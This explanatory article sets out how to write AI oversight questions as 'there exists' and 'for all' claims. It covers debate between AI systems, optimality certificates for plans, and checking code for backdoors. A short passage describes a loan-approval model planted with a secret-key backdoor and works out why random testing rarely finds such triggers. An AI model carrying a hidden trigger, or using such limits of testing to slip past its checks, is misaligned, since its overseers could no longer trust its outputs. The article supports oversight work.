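# Writing AI oversight questions as "there exists" and "for all" claims

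## What does it mean to write an oversight question with "there exists" and "for all"?

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system produces and deciding whether to accept it. The judge is whoever makes that decision, either a person or a weaker AI model that people already trust. Judging is easy when the judge could have done the task alone, and still manageable when good work is easy to recognise. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, which a person can assess without being able to perform it. Judging is harder when an answer may have "a flaw that is too subtle for the human to detect". The paper illustrates this with the board game Go. The program AlphaZero plays Go at a superhuman level, and nobody can tell how good one of its moves is without being roughly as strong a player.

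Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) describe its starting point as a function from situations to right answers that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. They caution that most of the theory assumes the AI's advantage is computational, whereas they think it more likely that the AI has learned facts about the world that people have not. In both cases, the judge has to rule on an answer that the judge could not have produced.

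An AI system might propose a plan and say that no better plan exists. It might write code and say that the code contains no backdoor, meaning a hidden function that a secret input switches on. Or it might present an argument with the strongest objection it could find and say that no stronger one exists. Whether each assurance is true depends on things the judge has never seen, namely the other plans, inputs or objections. Logical notation makes this dependence explicit and shows what a judge could check to settle the matter.

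### Quantifiers, witnesses and counterexamples

The manager of a hotel with two hundred smoke alarms claims that every alarm works. The alarms are the domain of the claim, the things it covers. The predicate is the yes-or-no condition to check for each alarm, here "sounds when someone presses the test button". The word "every" is the quantifier. Logic mostly uses two quantifiers, "for all" (written ∀) and "there exists" (written ∃). If W(x) stands for "alarm x works", the manager's claim is ∀x W(x), and the much weaker claim that at least one alarm works is ∃x W(x).

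To prove the weaker claim, it is enough to find one alarm that sounds. That alarm is a witness. To refute the manager's claim, it is enough to find one that stays silent, and that alarm is a counterexample. The two notions are closely related, because denying a quantified claim swaps the quantifier and negates the predicate (¬ is the sign for "not"):

- ¬∀x W(x) is equivalent to ∃x ¬W(x)
- ¬∃x W(x) is equivalent to ∀x ¬W(x)

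Refuting a "for all" claim therefore means proving a "there exists" claim. The silent alarm is both a counterexample to the manager's claim and a witness for the fire inspector's claim that some alarm is broken. The inspector's job is much easier, because finding one silent alarm ends the inspection, whereas the manager is not finished after 199 successful tests.

The manager can check two hundred alarms by walking the corridors, but no search can cover an infinite domain. Yudkowsky's *Arithmetical hierarchy* covers this case, using claims about all whole numbers. Searching the numbers can verify a "there exists" claim by finding an example, or refute a "for all" claim by finding a counterexample, but it can't verify a "for all" claim. One of Yudkowsky's examples is Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xʷ + yʷ = zʷ when w is greater than 2. A computer trying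 one combination after another could have refuted the theorem had it been false, but establishing it required a proof, which mathematicians completed in the 1990s. A proof is one kind of certificate, meaning an object short enough to check that settles a claim without a search of the domain.

A finite domain can still be too large for a judge to search before a deadline. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. Yudkowsky's classification doesn't account for deadlines, since it treats any finite domain as harmless on the grounds that a search of it eventually ends.

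### Why the order matters

Planning questions tend to need both quantifiers at once. Suppose a city is choosing among three plans for an outdoor festival, and three things might go wrong.

| | Rain | Heat | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | handles it | handles it | fails |
| Plan B | fails | handles it | handles it |
| Plan C | handles it | fails | handles it |

Every column contains a plan that works, so for every contingency there exists a plan that handles it. In symbols, this is ∀c ∃p H(p, c), where H(p, c) means "plan p handles contingency c". But every row contains a failure, so it is false that there exists a plan that handles every contingency, or ∃p ∀c H(p, c). The two formulas differ only in the order of their quantifiers.

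The order of "there exists" and "for all" shows when the city has to choose a plan. If the organisers can wait for the weather forecast and the union's vote, the first claim is enough, because they can then pick a plan to suit. If they have to sign contracts in the spring, they need a single plan that will work whatever happens, and they don't have one. The second claim implies the first, but not the other way round. In ordinary English, "we have a plan for whatever happens" could mean either, and a judge who takes it to mean the stronger claim when only the weaker is true will approve a festival that a strike can ruin.

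A claim of the form "there exists an x such that for all y" is an existential-universal claim, and it is harder to refute than the manager's claim about the alarms. Its denial swaps the quantifiers, so a critic must show that for every plan there exists a contingency it fails to handle. Showing that Plan A fails in a strike rules out only Plan A, and the critic must also show that Plan B fails in the rain and Plan C in the heat. This is easy with three plans. Over an infinite domain, as Yudkowsky notes, brute force can neither verify nor refute claims that mix the quantifiers, and examples can only raise or lower one's confidence.

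### Quantifiers as moves in a game

It is natural to think of a quantified claim as a game, because much depends on who chooses what and when. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Charles Sanders Peirce explained "every" and "some" in terms of who chooses the object in an 1898 lecture. Leon Henkin took up the idea again in the late 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka soon extended it to the other parts of a logical sentence.

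Two players read the formula from left to right. The first wants the claim to be true, and her opponent wants it to be false. At each "there exists" she picks something from the domain, and at each "for all" he does, each knowing what the other has picked so far. When no quantifiers remain, they check whether the predicate holds of the things they picked. If it does, she wins.

In the festival example, ∃p ∀c H(p, c) requires her to name a plan first. She loses whichever plan she picks, because he can answer A with "strike", B with "rain" and C with "heat". For ∀c ∃p H(p, c), he goes first, and she can answer rain with A, heat with B and strike with C. Those answers form a strategy, which is a rule that gives her a move in every situation she might face. It is a winning strategy because it succeeds whatever he does. In Hintikka's games, a claim is true exactly when the player defending it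 has a winning strategy. The games end after a fixed number of moves, so one player or the other always has a winning strategy. Denying the claim swaps the players' roles.

The definition refers to winning strategies and not to wins, which matters a good deal once someone proposes to use a game as evidence. If she names Plan A and her opponent carelessly replies "rain", she wins the play, and the claim that some plan handles everything is as false as before. A single play is informative only if there is reason to think that both players are good at it. Irving and colleagues depend on this when they cast two AI systems in the two roles: Alice picks x to make the human judge answer yes, and Bob, having seen x, picks y to make the judge answer no. (This is debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who picks the winner.)

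Paul Lorenzen devised a second, similar family of games, played between a Proponent and an Opponent. The Proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence under discussion is a theorem of intuitionistic logic, a stricter logic in which, for instance, proving "A or B" requires proving one of the two. Lorenzen's games therefore show what logic alone can prove, while Hintikka's show what is true of a particular domain. A judge who wonders whether Plan A would survive a strike is asking about a particular domain, that of plans and strikes, so Hintikka's reading fits.

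Philosophers have complained that it is unclear what the players in these games are supposed to be doing. Hintikka suggested that the first player is oneself, searching for something, and that the opponent is a hostile Nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this story "was never very convincing", because Nature's motives have nothing to do with the truth of a sentence. Oversight offers a better story, in which one player proposed the plan and wants the judge to accept it, and the other has the job of finding out what is wrong with it.

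### How much checking each form demands

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they require, uses quantifiers to define its classes of problems. It replaces the judge with a fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question ("polynomial time"). The classes differ in the help the algorithm receives.

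Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. Checking a proposed group is fast, because 300 people make only 44,850 pairs. Facebook's network of friends can illustrate all four classes that bear on oversight. In the formulas, q is the question, H is the fast judge, and x and y are things that someone might show the judge.

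| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | H(q) | Are these 300 users all friends with each other? |
| NP | ∃x H(q, x) | Is there a group of 300 users who are all friends? |
| coNP | ∀y H(q, y) | Does every group of 300 users include two who are not friends? |
| Σ₂P | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Does the largest group of mutual friends have exactly 300 members? |

(Strictly speaking, the classes concern the general problem, in which the size of the group is part of the question.)

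P contains the questions that the judge can answer unaided. *Notes for Lecture 7* (Trevisan, 2002) describes NP as the class of "does there exist" questions, where a yes answer has an efficient proof, such as the list of 300 names. The definition requires this witness to be reasonably short, since the judge needs time to read it. Trevisan describes coNP as the class of "is it true for all" questions. For these, a no answer has an efficient proof, because 300 mutual friends are a counterexample, but a yes answer does not seem to have one.

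Σ₂P (read "sigma two P") is the class of questions with a "there exists" followed by a "for all", and it contains both NP and coNP. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) introduces it with a question close to the last one in the table: in a network, does the largest set of points with no two linked have size exactly k? Anyone can exhibit a set of size k, but the other half of the claim, that no larger set exists, appears to lack a short certificate. In an example of Trevisan's, the "for all" claim is about the witness itself. The question is whether a given logical formula has an equivalent formula of at most a certain size. The witness would be the shorter formula, and its length is easy to measure. But the judge still has to check the "for all" claim that the two formulas agree under every assignment of true and false to their variables, and with n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments.

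Nobody has proved that these classes differ. Arora and Barak present as conjectures that P ≠ NP, that NP ≠ coNP, and that each further alternation of quantifiers yields a strictly larger class. They also prove that if P = NP, all of these classes equal P, so a fast judge could in principle settle existential-universal questions without help. Fortnow points out, however, that an algorithm showing P = NP could be too slow for anyone to use. He also notes that even if P ≠ NP, existing software could still handle the cases people care about.

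P versus NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. Anthropic and OpenAI had just published proofs that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different classes, but this does not settle P versus NP. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

The classes describe how difficulty grows in the worst case, for a judge who never makes a mistake. Lechner and colleagues doubt that any AI will solve worst-case problems of this kind, and suspect that systems which seem to do so have learned regularities in the cases that occur in practice. They also point out that human judges make mistakes. A claim's class is a useful guide to what kind of evidence could settle it, but not to how long a particular check will take.

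### The three claims in symbols

Now for the assurances about the plan, the code and the objection.

**Best plan.** The system proposes a plan p₀. Let Better(q, p) mean "plan q is better than plan p". The claim is ∀q ¬Better(q, p₀), where q ranges over all available plans. One better plan refutes it. Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on vacation. Given only the answer "Alaska", the judge can't tell whether a better destination exists. If a second system replies "Bali", the judge only has to compare the two places.

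Let Bad(C, x) mean "on input x, code C does something its user has not authorised". The claim that C has **no backdoor** is then ∀x ¬Bad(C, x), where x ranges over all inputs. A counterexample would be an input that triggers a hidden function.

The system has disclosed an objection o₀ to its own argument. The claim that no objection is stronger is written ∀o ¬Stronger(o, o₀), where o ranges over all objections to that argument. A single stronger objection refutes the claim.

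These formulas have the same form: one counterexample refutes the claim, but a judge who hasn't seen a counterexample hasn't seen a proof. Their domains are very different. Someone might be able to list all the plans. A program's inputs are typically finite but far too many to check one by one, and nobody can list the possible objections in advance. The predicates differ too. A judge can run a program on an input and see what it does, but "stronger" is vague, and in borderline cases neither the formula nor its denial is clearly true.

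"This plan is optimal" is easy to confuse with "there is a plan that is optimal." The first is ∀q ¬Better(q, p₀), a universal claim about a plan the judge has already been given. The second is ∃p ∀q ¬Better(q, p), which is existential-universal. A system that names p₀ has made the first player's move in the game, which removes the "there exists," but the opponent's reply, the "for all," remains. A witness for the second claim would be a plan, and the judge would have to accept the universal claim about that plan before accepting it as a witness.

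The second claim, that an optimal plan exists, also usually gives the judge no information about the merits of p₀. If the list of plans is finite and the ranking has no cycles, some plan must be optimal, because repeatedly moving from a plan to a better one must eventually end at a plan that no other plan beats. One can know this without knowing which plan it is. With infinitely many plans the claim can be false, as it would be if every plan could be improved by spending one more dollar.

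Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a case in which a "there exists" claim was much easier to check than a "for all" claim. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. A shortest round trip had to exist because the number of possible routes is finite, and anyone with the data could add up the length of Helsgaun's. Whether every other route was at least as long was a "for all" question. Researchers needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, to establish that no route was shorter than Helsgaun's.

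## What must a judge check to accept that a plan is the best one?

The claim that a plan p is the best one has two parts. Let A be the set of allowed plans (∈ means "belongs to"). The claim is then:

p ∈ A, and for every q ∈ A, p is at least as good as q.

The first part concerns only the plan the judge is checking. The second is a "for all" claim about every rival. It is slightly stronger than the earlier version, "no rival is better", because two plans can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. The two versions are equivalent when a single number measures how good each plan is, and most of what follows assumes such a number.

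### What the judge has to settle first

Nobody can say whether a plan is the best one before settling which plans are allowed (the set A), how to compare two plans and which facts to take as given. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* shows how precise these have to be. The allowed plans are round trips that visit every bar on a list taken from a police database, and the best is the one with the shortest total walking time, a little over 178 days. The assumed facts are about 3.4 billion walking times, one for each pair of bars, which routing software estimated. The researchers proved that, with these times, no other order of visits is faster. If the software missed a footbridge, the proof is still correct, but another tour may be quicker on foot.

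The judge should be especially careful about A, the set of allowed plans. A system that chooses A can make almost any plan optimal, because a plan is always the best member of a set that contains only that plan.

A correct proof that a plan is optimal can still be about the wrong problem. *RPX* (2026) presents a method for certifying the changes AI agents make when they rewrite an optimisation model in a different form. The guarantee covers only the relation between the two numerical models, so someone must separately check that the model matches the request a person wrote in ordinary language.

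*The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) reports a mistake of this kind. Pandey's software searches for small circuits that carry out one step of a cipher. For the cipher CLEFIA, it started from the wrong matrix, and a certificate that the circuit matched this matrix would have passed every check. A standard method revealed the error because it needed 134 gates, while the published count was 121.

### One rival, one comparison

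Irving and colleagues conclude from their vacation example, in which Alice proposes "Alaska" and Bob replies "Bali", that a judge who can correctly rank any two destinations doesn't need to see the full list to find the best one. If Alice names a destination that isn't the best, Bob names a better one and wins, so she can win only by starting with the best.

The argument works only if Bob is good at finding better destinations and the judge compares them correctly. In the example, Bali wins at first because it sounds warmer. Then Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They are now arguing about whether Bali is an allowed plan. The comparison looked like a single check but depended on facts the judge had not thought of, which is why Irving and colleagues let debates run for more than two turns.

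Alice may not defend her claim by switching to a third destination. If she replies to "Bali" with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win. She claimed that Alaska is the best destination, and Bali was enough to refute that, even if Hawaii is better than Bali.

### When the result depends on events

The organisers of the festival discussed earlier had three plans, and each of them failed in one of three contingencies. Suppose that they now estimate attendance, in thousands of visitors:

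| | Rain | Heat | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Plan B | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Plan C | 7 | 3 | 9 |

Plan A draws at least 4,000 visitors whatever happens. Rain can reduce Plan B's attendance to 2,000, and heat can reduce Plan C's to 3,000. Plan A therefore has the best worst case, although for each event there is another plan that draws more people.

Write v(p, e) for the value of plan p if event e occurs. The claim that p is best in the worst case, with a guarantee of c, is then:

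- ∀e v(p, e) ≥ c (whatever happens, p achieves at least c), and
- ∀q ∃e v(q, e) ≤ c (every rival has some event that holds it to c or less).

The second line is harder to refute than the ordinary claim of optimality because it contains a "there exists". A critic might object that Plan B would draw 8,000 people in a strike, twice as many as Plan A. That is true, but it doesn't refute the line, because Plan B does no better than Plan A in rain. To refute the second line, the critic has to produce a rival that does better than c in every event, so the judge has to check a "for all" claim before accepting the counterexample. The first line is simpler to refute, since one event in which Plan A draws fewer than 4,000 people is enough.

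If the system also has to find the plan, the question becomes whether there exists a plan such that, for every rival plan, there exists an event that keeps the rival from doing better. As a game, this takes three moves: a plan, a rival and an event.

Occasionally every rival plan does badly in the same event, and the judge can check that event alone. That isn't true of the festival, because Plan C does well in the rain and Plan B does well in the heat, so the proposer must name a separate event for each rival. The guarantee also covers only the listed events. If an unlisted event such as a power cut would empty the site, the result could still fall below 4,000.

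### Replacing the search with a certificate

A workshop makes two kinds of lamp. A batch of the first kind earns 3 (in thousands of euros) and a batch of the second earns 2. The workers can make at most 4 batches in total, and there are parts for at most 2 batches of the first kind. With x batches of the first kind and y of the second, the problem is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to

- x + y ≤ 4
- x ≤ 2
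- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

An AI system proposes x = 2 and y = 2, which earns 10. Part-batches are allowed, so there are infinitely many rivals and no search can cover them. But the system can add a certificate consisting of two numbers, 2 and 1. The judge multiplies the first constraint by 2 and the second by 1, then adds the results:

- 2x + 2y ≤ 8
- x ≤ 2
- 3x + 2y ≤ 10

Every allowed plan satisfies the two constraints, so it also satisfies their sum. The left side of the sum is the profit, so no allowed plan can earn more than 10. The proposed plan earns 10, so it is optimal.

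The judge had to check that the plan obeys the constraints, that neither multiplier is negative and that the arithmetic is right. The judge didn't need to know how the system found the multipliers or whether it was trustworthy. Badly chosen multipliers that pass these checks still give a true bound, but it may be too loose to show that the plan is best. For example, the multipliers 3 and 0 give 3x + 3y ≤ 12. Since y is not negative, 3x + 2y is also at most 12, but this doesn't rule out a plan that earns 11.

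Problems of this kind, with a linear quantity to maximise and linear constraints, are called linear programs. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is another linear program, called the dual. By the duality theorem, if a linear program has a best plan, some set of multipliers gives a bound equal to that plan's value. The "for all" claim "for every plan, the profit is at most 10" is therefore equivalent to the "there exists" claim "there exist multipliers that prove a bound of 10", and those multipliers are a short witness.

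This guarantee fails when plans must use whole units, as when a company must either send a van or keep it in the garage. Even the best multipliers may then leave a gap between the bound and the value of the best plan. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which documents a widely used optimisation program, describes certificates that use further rules to close the gap. One rule is rounding. If x and y are whole numbers and x + y ≤ 3.5, then x + y ≤ 3. Another rule splits the plans into two groups, such as those with x ≤ 1 and those with x ≥ 2, and proves the bound for each. Every whole-number plan is in one of the groups, so the bound holds for all of them. Each group may need splitting again, though, and the certificate grows with every split.

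### What real certificates cost

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a given set of places. The aim is now to minimise, so the certificate has to show that no tour is shorter than some length. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) traces the method to a 1954 paper on 49 cities in the United States. That paper allowed "tours" that travel fractions of a link between two cities, which turned the problem into a linear program. Every real tour remained a candidate, so a lower bound for the linear program was also a lower bound for real tours. The bound matched the length of the paper's tour, and the proof was short enough to check by hand.

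The tour of 85,900 cities has length 142,382,641, and a linear program alone shows only that no tour is shorter than about 142,381,678. Applegate and colleagues therefore split the tours into groups and proved a bound above 142,382,640 for each group. Since all distances are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than theirs. Finding the solution and its proof took more than 136 years of processor time. The certificate is a 32.2-megabyte file, which one computer checked in about 569 hours, roughly a two-thousandth of the time needed to produce it. Checking the 826 inequalities, out of 18,312, that did not fit any known pattern took nearly all of those hours. Storing further proofs would have shortened the check but made the file much larger.

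Researchers have since solved larger problems, including one with 119,614 stars, according to the University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs*. As with the Swedish tour, finding the best route can take much less time than proving that it is the best. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun found the optimal tour of the Korean bars in December 2024, the day after he received the data. The proof followed about two months later, and the whole computation used about 44 years of processor time. There are about 2 × 10³⁶⁷³⁰⁸ possible tours, so neither finding the route nor proving it optimal involved trying them all.

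AI systems more often propose sequences of actions than tours. Classical planning is the branch of AI that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal, where each action has a fixed cost and a predictable effect. In *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023) tried two kinds of certificate. The first is a proof that the goal can't be reached on a budget just below the cost of the proposed plan. Producing this proof can take far more work than finding the plan. Suppose the goal is to turn on n lights, each with its own switch. A good planning program needs only n steps to find the plan, but with the smaller budget it has to work through 2ⁿ − 1 − n states, which is more than a billion for 30 lights.

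The second kind of certificate proves lower bounds on the cost of finishing from each state. If one action costs 6 and leads to a state at least 2 from the goal, and the only alternative costs 4 and leads to a state at least 5 from the goal, then finishing costs at least 8. Recording this reasoning made the programs about ten times slower on average. Within the limits on time and memory, they produced certificates for 88% of the tasks that the unmodified program could solve with one search method, and 82% with another. A separate checker finished checking 98% and 86% of these certificates, respectively, and found no plan wrongly called optimal.

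Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, look for a property that links every reachable state to the cost of reaching it. For the lights, a suitable property is "the number of lights on is no greater than the amount spent", if each switch costs 1. The certificate must prove that

- the property holds at the start, when nothing is on and nothing has been spent,
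- no action can break it, since each switch adds one light and one unit of cost, and
- no state that reaches the goal for less than the claimed cost has the property.

If 30 lights are on, at least 30 units have been used, so no plan can use fewer than 30. Proving this does not require visiting a billion states. Dold and colleagues argue that, for the planning methods they analysed, recording such proofs multiplies the running time by at most a constant. Their result is theoretical, and they do not measure the constant.

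A judge who relies on these certificates also has to trust the reasoning behind the format. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, gives a machine-checked proof that a valid certificate rules out lower-cost plans. AI models wrote much of the entry, and Claude Fable 5 wrote the later parts with little human guidance. The judge doesn't have to trust those models, because the proof checker checks their work, but someone should still read the theorem statement to confirm that it is the right one.

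Many optimisation programs can now write down each step of their reasoning for a second program to check, which is called proof logging. It has caught mistakes. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports nine false claims of optimality by Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on four problems, and four wrong results from an exact version of SCIP. A judge who looked only at the proposed solutions could have missed these errors, because a solution can meet every constraint and have the stated objective value without being the best. Logging increased the running time by a median of 10.7%. Checking the logs took much longer, a median of 588% of the solving time, and 712 of 741 logs passed within a ten-hour limit.

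Pandey's circuits were easier to check. Earlier runs had reported 121 circuits as the smallest possible, and Pandey wanted proof for each that no circuit with one gate fewer would work. A simple counting argument settled 10 cases and an independent checker verified proofs for the other 111, confirming all the earlier results. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes and took 1.9 times as long to check as to produce. The largest was 301 megabytes and took 440 seconds to check.

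Proof logging doesn't yet cover everything a solver does. SCIP 10.0 can write a certificate with an overhead no greater than the solving time, but the certificate covers only the steps after "presolving", when the program simplifies the problem. It therefore certifies the best solution to the simplified problem, and an error in the simplification could go unnoticed. Pandey's proofs have a similar gap, since each is about a logical formula, and only an argument in ordinary prose connects that formula to the question about circuits. The judge must still take these steps on trust, but they are known and much smaller than the whole solver.

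### When to expect no short certificate

Linear programs always have short certificates of optimality, but the travelling-salesman problem probably does not. If every true claim of the form "no tour is shorter than L" had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be equal. So if they differ, as conjectured, no certificate format keeps all the certificates short as the number of cities grows.

A problem's size does not reliably predict how hard it is. The certificate for 85,900 cities takes up 32 megabytes, while Pandey's proof for a circuit with only seven inputs takes up 301. Pandey's solver returned answers erratically at ten inputs and returned none at eleven. Practical work on ciphers uses 32 or 64 inputs.

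Sometimes even the plan is too long to read. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving n discs from one peg to another takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or about 18 quintillion for 64 discs. Claims about the worst case add another difficulty, because the certificate must contain an answer to every rival, and the answers may share no pattern that would make it shorter.

A certificate that a plan is the best of infinitely many may have to be a mathematical proof that only specialists can read. The moving-sofa problem asks for the largest shape, by area, that can slide round the corner of an L-shaped hallway one unit wide. Joseph Gerver proposed a shape in 1992, and anyone can check that it fits. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean mathematician solves decades-old 'moving sofa problem'* (2026) reports that others used computers to test possible shapes one by one. Baek Jin-eon proved that no larger shape fits in late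 2024, in a paper of more than 100 pages.

For many plans that people care about, such as a vacation, no one has written down the constraints, so the judge cannot multiply and add them to prove that a plan is the best one. The judge can only compare the plan with one rival at a time, and confidence that it is the best should depend on how good the search for rivals was.

### Settling for a weaker claim

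A judge who can't establish that a plan is the best one may not need to establish it. Here v(p) is the value of the proposed plan p, s is the current plan, and R₁ to Rₖ are requirements.

| Claim | In symbols | What the judge checks | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5% of the best | ∀q v(p) ≥ 0.95 × v(q) | A bound close to v(p) | Up to 5% of the best value |
| Better than the current plan | v(p) > v(s) | One comparison | Any information about other rivals |
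| Meets these requirements | R₁(p) and … and Rₖ(p) | Each requirement | Anything missing from the list |

The claim that a plan is within 5% of the best is still a "for all" claim, but its certificate can be much easier to find, since the bound no longer has to match the plan's profit exactly. If the workshop makes 2 batches of the first lamp and 1.8 of the second, it earns 9.6. The bound of 10 proves that this is at least 96% of the best profit, while the weaker bound of 12 proves only 80% for the same plan. If the gap between the profit and the bound is large, a judge can't tell whether the plan is poor or the bound is too loose.

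These claims can be very tight for very large problems. Researchers at the University of Waterloo have a tour of 1,331,906,450 stars and a proof that it is at most 1.0038 times as long as the shortest one. The university's *gaia2079471 challenge* gives a tour of 2,079,471 stars that is about 28.9 million parsecs long and at most 213.4 parsecs longer than the shortest one. No one knows whether this tour is the shortest, but for most practical purposes it would hardly matter.

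Another way to support such a claim is to prove something about the method that produced the plan. Quanta Magazine's *One-Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* (2017) mentions an old method for finding a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, when each trip is the same length in both directions. Mathematicians prove the "for all" claim once, for every map that meets the method's assumptions. The judge then has to confirm that the map in question meets them and that the system used the method. A particular route may be much closer to the shortest than the guarantee implies, because the guarantee has to hold for even the hardest map.

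Percentages also require a scale with a sensible zero. If the workshop receives a grant of 90 regardless of what it makes, the plan that earned 96% of the best profit earns 99.6% of the best income, though the plan is no better. "Within 5% of the best" has no clear meaning for a judge who can rank two vacations but can't put numbers on them.

The claim that a plan is better than the current one needs no quantifier, because the judge only has to compare two plans. This makes the claim attractive when the current plan is bad and a decision is urgent. But a long series of improvements may not end near the optimum. One step of the AES cipher has been a standard test for circuit designers, and Pandey counts nine published results since 2001, with the number of gates falling from 108 to 88. The latest used OpenAI's models. Each design could be checked by running it, but all except the last have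 turned out not to be optimal. Nobody knows whether the last is optimal, and the only available lower bound, from a simple count, is 32 gates.

Delivery routes are often in the same position. CVRPLib, a library of test problems in which a fleet of vehicles must serve a set of customers, includes a popular set of 100 problems. Researchers have proved solutions optimal for 61 of them. The best-known solutions to most of the other 39 are probably optimal too, but a company using one has no proof that it is the cheapest.

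A judge can check the claim that a plan "meets these requirements" without comparing it with other plans. This kind of check is routine in planning. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof Logging for Optimal Planning* that if the claim is only that a sequence of actions reaches the goal, the sequence itself is the proof, because a validator can carry out the actions one by one and check whether they reach it. A judge who knows the most a delivery may cost can make that limit a requirement, and then doesn't need to check whether a cheaper plan exists.

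Training a system to satisfy a list of requirements doesn't train it to protect anything the list leaves out, and a plan that passes every test may be much worse than an alternative nobody asked about. The list may also be harder to check than it looks. One observation can confirm that "the parcel arrives on Tuesday", but "parcels arrive on time in any weather" is a "for all" claim, and listing it as a requirement doesn't make it easier to verify.

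## What must a judge check to accept that code contains no backdoor?

The claim that code has no backdoor, written earlier as ∀x ¬Bad(C, x), depends on what counts as unauthorised behaviour. To settle that, the judge needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. If S(C, x) means "the behaviour of program C on input x meets the specification", the claim becomes:

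∀x S(C, x)

For a program that handles bank transfers, the specification might include the rule that money leaves an account only with the owner's approval.

The specification has to mention everything the judge cares about. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in the right order, a program that sorts correctly and also sends a copy of the list to a stranger satisfies the specification on every input.

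### Violating inputs and planted ones

Definitions of a backdoor usually include intent. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, define one as a construct that a system's maker deliberately adds without the user's knowledge and that compromises the security the user expects. They divide it into an input source, a trigger that tests the input, a payload that runs when the test succeeds, and the privileged state the payload leads to. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, counts a mechanism as a backdoor only if it meets all three of his proposed tests, which are intent, consent and access.

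"No violating input exists" is a claim about code, and it is what the formula above expresses. "No one planted a violating input on purpose" is also a claim about people. Let Planted(a, x) mean "a deliberately made the program misbehave on x", where a ranges over everyone who worked on the program, including AI systems. With ∧ for "and", the claim about people is:

∀x ∀a ¬(¬S(C, x) ∧ Planted(a, x))

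A proof of ∀x S(C, x) also shows that the code contains no backdoor, because nobody can have planted a violating input if none exists. The judge then doesn't need to investigate anyone's motives. But code with no backdoor can still have violating inputs, because honest programmers make mistakes, and a thief can exploit a mistake as easily as a backdoor.

Motives are hard to establish from code. Thomas and Francillon treat a hard-coded password that skips the normal login as plainly intentional. But they call a backdoor deniable if it looks like an ordinary programming error, because no technical test can then tell the two apart. An investigator can search the version history for whoever added the lines and ask whether there was a legitimate reason, but this relies on human judgement and doesn't prove intent. None of the eleven real backdoors they tabulate is deniable by their definition,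 which may be partly because people who find a deniable backdoor report it as a bug.

Motive matters more once the judge has found a violation. An honest mistake needs correcting, but if the author planted the violation, the judge also has reason to distrust everything else that author wrote.

### Secrets and pairs of runs

Some requirements are not conditions on a single run. Suppose a program reads a public request r and a secret key k, and its answer must reveal nothing about the key. If the answer is 7, that may be harmless, or 7 may be the last digit of the key. To find out, a tester has to repeat the request with a different key and see whether the answer changes. Writing C(r, k) for the answer, the requirement is:

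∀r ∀k ∀k′ C(r, k) = C(r, k′)

Noninterference means that a program's answer to a request does not depend on the secret key. A counterexample is one request and two keys for which the program gives different answers. The answer must include anything an outsider can observe, such as how long the program takes. This requirement can be too strict. A login program, for example, has to reveal whether a guessed password was right, so its specification must list the leaks it permits.

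Pairs of inputs also matter when a program makes decisions about people. The leading example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. Anyone with the company's secret key can guarantee an application's approval by changing it very slightly. The approval may not look wrong on its own, but the model's refusal of an almost identical application is evidence of a backdoor.

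### What testing can establish

Suppose a program reads one 64-bit number and misbehaves on only one value. A tester who tries about a billion (2³⁰) random values has a probability of about 2³⁰ / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁻³⁴, or one in 17 billion, of finding the trigger. If the trigger is a particular pair of 64-bit numbers, the probability falls to about 2⁻⁹⁸ for the same number of tests.

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues give the general formula in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. If a program fails on a share ε of inputs, k independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. For a program that fails on one input in 10,000, a thousand such tests miss the failure about 90% of the time.

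By the same formula, if a program failed on more than about 3 inputs in a billion, 2³⁰ random tests would reveal a failure at least 95% of the time. Passing them all is reassuring if the only concern is accidents and the inputs in use resemble those tested. But an attacker needs only one failing input, and 3 in a billion of all 64-bit numbers is still about 50 billion numbers.

Testers also overlook cases that nobody planned to hide. Amrollahi and colleagues describe an error in Java's standard search routine that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The routine computed a midpoint by adding two list positions, and no one had tested it on a list long enough for the sum to exceed the largest integer it could store.

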